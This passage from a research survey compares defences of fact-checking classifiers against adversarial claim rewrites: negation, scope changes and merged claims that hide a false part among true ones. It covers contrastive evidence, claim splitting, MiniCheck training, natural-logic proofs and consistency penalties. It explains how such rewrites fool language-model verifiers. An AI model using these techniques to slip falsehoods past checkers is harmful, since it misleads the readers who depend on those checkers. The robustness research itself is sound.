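The filter was too lenient on edits that keep the label. The paper describes the test as mutual entailment, but the published prompt only has GPT-4o check whether the two sentences contradict each other. A rewrite that adds a release date the evidence doesn't mention would pass and stay labelled Supported in the training data. Examples like this train a classifier to overlook unsupported details, which is the weakness that merged claims exploit.

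Gaskell and colleagues avoided this problem by using a symbolic solver to compute the label of every rewrite. After further training on those rewrites, RoBERTa-large's accuracy rose from 71.4% to 96.9% on attacked items and from 99.3% to 99.7% on ordinary ones. A much smaller model's accuracy rose from 47.5% to 85.4% on attacked items and from 75.7% to 89.1% on ordinary ones.

These gains are far larger than AdvERSEM's, and correct labels are one likely reason. The texts are also much simpler, since software generated them from a few sentence patterns. Gaskell and colleagues didn't train a new attacker against the improved models, so the models may have weaknesses that the old attack didn't expose.

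### Contrastive evidence

Changing the evidence instead of the claim makes labels easier to control. *Get Your Vitamin C!* pairs one claim with two nearly identical pieces of evidence, only one of which supports it. Its dataset, VitaminC, contains over 400,000 claim-evidence pairs drawn from more than 100,000 Wikipedia revisions that changed a fact, and from additional artificial revisions.

The next table applies the idea to negation, with one evidence sentence that dates the film to 2007 and an invented one that dates it to 2010.

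| Claim about *Reign Over Me* | Evidence gives 2007 | Evidence gives 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Made in 2007 | Supported | Refuted |
| Made in 2010 | Refuted | Supported |
| Not made in 2007 | Refuted | Supported |
| Not made in 2010 | Supported | Refuted |

Each claim is Supported once and Refuted once, so a classifier that reads only the claim can't do better than 50%. The word "not" no longer predicts either label. Shared words don't predict the label either, because the year in the claim matches the evidence in four of the eight pairs, and two of those four are Refuted. The classifier can get all eight right only by checking whether the year matches and reversing the answer when the claim is negated.

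Training on VitaminC raised accuracy by 10 points on adversarial fact-checking tests and by 6 points on adversarial natural language inference (NLI). These are overall figures, so they don't measure how much the training helped with scope, negation or merged claims. The method stops a classifier from using "not" as a shortcut only if the training pairs include enough negated claims.

### Edits the classifier did not train on

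An attacker can switch to an edit that the developers left out, so a defence is more useful if its gains carry over to such edits. The results so far are mixed. In Geiger and colleagues' experiment, BERT learned to handle nouns it had never seen under negation in training. But when Yanaka and colleagues trained BERT on downward contexts, its accuracy on phrases under two downward words fell by more than 45 points.

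AdvERSEM provides a further test, because Dhole and colleagues also swapped names, dates and numbers directly in the sentence. The retrained model from the AVeriTeC test, which they describe as trained on graph edits, averaged 56.8% accuracy on these swaps, against 53.8% for the model trained on unedited claims. It did better on two of the four kinds of swap and worse on the other two, so there is little sign of a general gain.

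Attacks carry over between models more reliably. In Gaskell and colleagues' study, 84.4% of the rewrites that fooled RoBERTa-large also fooled the smaller RoBERTa-base. One set of correctly labelled rewrites could therefore help repair several models, at least if the models are as closely related as these two.

### Splitting a merged claim

Claim splitting is meant to stop true parts from hiding a false one. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) describes the usual procedure. A language model splits the text into short claims, a search finds evidence for each, a classifier gives each a score or verdict, and a rule combines the results.

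Take the claim "Bullitt is a 1968 American thriller that Phillip D'Antoni produced and directed".

| Part | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Bullitt came out in 1968 | Supported |
| Bullitt is an American thriller | Supported |
| Phillip D'Antoni produced Bullitt | Supported |
| Phillip D'Antoni directed Bullitt | Refuted |

The label table for merged claims labels the whole claim Refuted if any part is Refuted. *CLATTER* (2025), a method for finding unsupported statements in text from language models, similarly accepts a claim only if the source document entails every part.

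Such a strict rule lets one mistaken verdict sink a true claim. To soften it, Hu and colleagues combine the scores s₁ to sₙ of the n parts using the harmonic mean

n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + ... + 1/sₙ)

and accept the claim if the result is above 0.5. This mean gives low scores more weight than an ordinary average does. With three true parts at 0.95 and a false part at 0.05, it is 0.17, so the system rejects the claim. But suppose the classifier is less sure and gives the false part 0.3. That is still a rejection if the part stands alone, but two true parts at 0.95 raise the harmonic mean to 0.55, and the system accepts the merged claim. The softer rule therefore brings back some of the weakness that splitting was supposed to remove.

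Splitting a claim can also change its meaning. The splits below are invented examples, and their verdicts follow the rule that a claim is true only if all its parts are true.

| Claim | Correct label | Parts after a faulty split | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullitt came out in 1968 and Phillip D'Antoni did not direct it | Supported | It came out in 1968; D'Antoni directed it | Refuted |
| Bullitt came out in 1968 and is the only film Peter Yates directed | Not Enough Information | It came out in 1968; Yates directed it | Supported |
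| It is not true that Peter Yates and Phillip D'Antoni both directed Bullitt | Supported | Yates did not direct it; D'Antoni did not direct it | Refuted |

Losing "only" is the most useful of these errors to someone spreading a falsehood, because the system accepts a claim that the evidence doesn't support. In the last row, the split distributes the negation wrongly, although no word is missing. "Not both" means that at least one of them did not direct the film, so the parts should be joined by "or". A system that always requires every part to be true will make the same kind of mistake with any claim joined by "or".

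Developers can write instructions to prevent some of these losses. The prompt in *TriQua* (2026) instructs the model to copy a negation into the verb phrase of each part, so that "did not direct" stays together. This should help with "not", but "only" and "because" describe how the parts relate, so they may not fit in any single part. The errors Hu and colleagues found include missing causal, comparative and contrastive relations, as well as vague references, needless fragments and changed meanings.

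Such errors seem uncommon in ordinary text. *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual check of 120 splits. Eleven had problems, and five of those slightly changed the meaning. Correcting the faulty splits changed the final score by an average of 0.07 for the affected texts and 0.006 over the whole sample. An attacker would choose sentences that are hard to split, so the error rate on attacked claims could be much higher.

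How finely a claim is split depends on the method. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that only two of the several methods it compared always separated "captivate and inspire". The worked examples in the prompt seemed to matter more than the instructions. If a method keeps two claims together, the classifier still receives a merged claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this recurring error, in which the system treated a statement with several parts as one unit and accepted it on partial evidence.

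### When splitting lowers accuracy

Several studies of ordinary claims have compared verdicts on whole claims with verdicts on their parts. Hu and colleagues tried three ways of splitting claims. *MiniCheck* (2024) included the comparison in a study of small, cheap fact-checking models. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, split claims by who, what, when, where, why and how.

| Study | Classifier | Claims | Whole | Split |
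|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | AlignScore | Wikipedia sentences | 54.8% | 52.2% to 56.9% |
| Hu and colleagues | MiniCheck | Wikipedia sentences | 80.0% | 71.1% to 76.8% |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | ChatGPT responses | 65.3% | 57.9% to 67.3% |
| *MiniCheck* | GPT-4 | Ten datasets | 75.3% | 75.6% |
| Dey and Collomosse | Llama-3.1-8B | FEVER | 81.7% | 69.0% |
| Dey and Collomosse | Qwen3-4B | FEVER | 88.2% | 64.6% |
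| Dey and Collomosse | Gemma2-9B | FEVER | 88.7% | 61.1% |

(The FEVER rows give plain accuracy. The others give balanced accuracy, which counts supported and unsupported claims equally.)

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting mostly helps weaker classifiers, which judge simpler claims more accurately. Strong classifiers could already judge the whole claim, so splitting mainly adds errors from the split itself and from the extra searches. The researchers avoided some of these errors by having a model review and correct its own split. With the finest-grained splitting method, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the ChatGPT responses from 57.9% to 67.0%.

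The large losses on FEVER make sense because most FEVER claims contain only one fact, and splitting them by six questions gives fragments too vague to check. Dey and Collomosse reduced these losses by adding a step that compares the collected evidence with the full claim before the final verdict. This raised accuracy to 78.7% for Gemma2-9B and 84.5% for Qwen3-4B, though both models were still more accurate on whole claims. Across the cases where splitting had lowered accuracy, the extra step recovered about half the loss.

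Checking the full claim also protects against what Dey and Collomosse call patchwork evidence, where a different document about a different event supports each fragment. The same error could occur with the *Home for the Holidays* claim about an actress born in Georgia.

The most relevant experiment for merging attacks uses claims with several real parts. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 Twitter rumours into 1,169 parts. Annotators labelled each part and marked the evidence for it. The table shows how well Qwen3-14B then judged the whole claims, measured by F1 score (which combines precision and recall, here out of 100).

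| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole claim and its evidence | 56.4 |
| Parts with correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 58.7 |
| Parts with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 62.7 |
| Parts without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 54.9 |
| Parts with a model's verdicts, each with its own evidence | 59.6 |
| Parts with a model's verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 43.4 |

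The best result needed people to select the evidence and judge every part, and an automatic system doesn't have that help. The last row is closest to ordinary use and is 13 points worse than not splitting. On MMM-Fact, a larger fact-checking dataset, the model received the parts without verdicts, and splitting cut its F1 score from 75.5 to 68.8.

Qwen3-14B also labelled only 31% of the false parts as false. This figure matters more than the overall score because a merging attack depends on the classifier accepting one false part. If the classifier accepts a false part, a rule for combining verdicts can't use that part to reject the claim.

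No study in this group tested splitting on claims merged to deceive a classifier. The nearest evidence comes from the DECEIVE-AFC tests. HiSS splits claims and LEMMA doesn't, but they lost about the same amount of accuracy. Those results don't separate merged claims from other rewrites.

Splitting is also expensive. In the MiniCheck study, claims typically had two to four parts, and running GPT-4 on about 13,000 test items cost $212 with splitting and $107 without it. Splitting raised accuracy by 0.3 points. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) presents a method for learning how finely to split claims for a given classifier, using the classifier's confidence as the guide. Classifiers are usually more accurate on ordinary claims when they are more confident, but attacks can produce confident mistakes, as the second "not" did in the toy classifier.

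### Training a classifier to check every part

A classifier can learn to check every part of a claim without splitting the claim at run time. To build its training data, *MiniCheck* takes separate facts, each already labelled as supported or unsupported by a document, and merges them into longer claims. A merged claim gets the label "unsupported" if the document fails to support even one of its facts, so the classifier trains on many claims that are mostly supported but that it must still reject.

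The researchers combined 14,000 of these artificial examples with 21,000 difficult NLI pairs. A model with 770 million parameters trained on this mixture had an average balanced accuracy of 74.7%, close to GPT-4's 75.3%. The same base model trained only on a larger set of NLI pairs reached 61.4%. Running the small model on the whole benchmark cost $0.24, over 400 times less than GPT-4. Splitting the claims first lowered the small model's accuracy to 73.3%.

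The design addresses the tendency to accept a claim because most of it matches. But the benchmark consists mainly of sentences that language models wrote in ordinary use, so it doesn't show how the model would handle deliberately merged claims. The labels also combine Refuted with Not Enough Information, so a platform using the model can't tell whether a rejected claim is false or merely unconfirmed.

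### Verdicts from natural-logic proofs

ProoFVer (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2022) replaces the classifier's single judgement with a proof. A language model matches each phrase of the claim with a phrase of the evidence and labels each pair with the natural-logic relation between them. A small fixed program then reads the relations in order and computes the verdict. The proof for the 2010 claim might look like this.

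| Evidence | Claim | Relation | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reign Over Me | Reign Over Me | Equivalence | Supported |
| American drama film | American film | Forward entailment | Supported |
| 2007 | 2010 | Alternation | Refuted |

If the claim contains "not", the proof gains a step with the negation relation, which changes Refuted to Supported. A second negation changes the verdict back to Refuted, so the program handles double negation by design.

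This guarantee covers only the combining of relations. The language model still has to choose each relation, and it can overlook a "not" or mistake a downward context for an upward one. The order of the steps matters too. Suppose the claim mentions 2010, the wrong year, before it calls the drama a film. The verdict is Refuted after the year, but strict natural logic can't keep that verdict after the step from "drama" to the broader "film", because two claims can exclude each other while a broader version of one is compatible with the other. A program that followed these rules would return Not Enough Information, although the evidence refutes the claim.

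On a test set of altered claims and evidence, ProoFVer scored 13.21 points higher than the next best system. A 2023 successor, QA-NatVer, finds the relations by asking a language model questions about each pair of phrases, so it needs no proofs for training. With only a few labelled examples, it beat the best earlier system on FEVER by 4.3 points. Neither result is broken down by scope, negation and merging. Both systems produce a chain of phrases and relations for each claim, which takes more computation than producing a single label.

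### Penalising contradictory verdicts

A classifier can also learn logical relations through its training loss. Under the label rules, a claim C is Supported exactly when its negation ¬C is Refuted, so the two probabilities should match. Developers can add a penalty for any difference:

penalty = | ln P(Supported | C) − ln P(Refuted | ¬C) |

The next table applies this penalty to the two faulty classifiers from the toy example, using their odds for each claim.

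| Classifier | Claim C | P(Supported given C) | P(Refuted given ¬C) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts "not" towards Refuted | Made in 2007 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Counts "not" towards Refuted | Made in 2010 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 1.77 |
| Ignores "not" | Made in 2007 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1.61 |
| Ignores "not" | Made in 2010 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.61 |

The penalty exposes both faults without anyone having to know which claims are true, so developers could use it on large numbers of unlabelled claims. It can't replace labelled data, though, because a classifier incurs no penalty if it gives every label the same probability or reverses every verdict.

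The same approach works for scope. If a rewrite C\* is weaker than C, it should be at least as probable, so the penalty applies only in one direction:

penalty = max(0, ln P(Supported | C) − ln P(Supported | C\*))

A classifier that gives "made in 2007" a probability of 0.9 and "made in the 2000s" only 0.6 would get a penalty of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the developers get the relation between two claims wrong, such as by treating "was never born" as the plain negation of "was born in Paris", the penalty pushes the classifier towards a mistake.

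In 2019, Li, Gupta and colleagues turned logical rules into penalties of this kind for NLI in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*. They found that the penalties could make predictions more consistent without reducing accuracy. Their rules concerned the order of the two sentences and chains of three sentences, not negated claims. Ghosh and colleagues also trained language models to be more consistent, and their training was closer to fact-checking because it included negated statements. These penalties roughly double the work for each training example, because the classifier has to process both versions, but they add no work when the trained classifier runs.

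### Which defences have faced which edits

The table includes defences from earlier sections. "Not separately" means that the published results combine several kinds of edit.

| Defence | Scope and hedges | Negation | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on graph edits, by Dhole and colleagues | Added details and hedges, on 200 claims | Yes, on the same 200 claims | Only as added events |
| Training on solver-labelled rewrites, by Gaskell and colleagues | No | Not separately, in artificial text | No |
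| Training on noun replacements, by Geiger and colleagues | Yes, under "not" | Yes, one "not" | No |
| Training on downward contexts, by Yanaka and colleagues | Yes, with losses in upward contexts | Two downward words, with a large loss | No |
| Contrastive evidence (VitaminC) | Not separately | Not separately | Not separately |
| A prediction after each evidence sentence, by Hidey and colleagues | No | No | Yes, with more than double the accuracy on conjunctions |
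| Claim splitting | Not separately (HiSS against DECEIVE-AFC) | Not separately (same test) | Not separately (same test) |
| Training on merged facts (MiniCheck) | No | No | Ordinary claims only |
| Natural-logic proofs (ProoFVer, QA-NatVer) | Not separately | Not separately | Not separately |
| Consistency training, by Ghosh and colleagues | No | Yes, for consistency | Yes, for consistency |
| Simplifying the text first, by Bethany and colleagues | Not separately, in rewrites with many hedges | No | No |
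| Reversing toxicity scores, by Alexiou and Mertoguno | No | Yes, but only on text presumed harmless | No |
| Checking queries and evidence before the verdict, suggested by Ou and colleagues | No | No | No |
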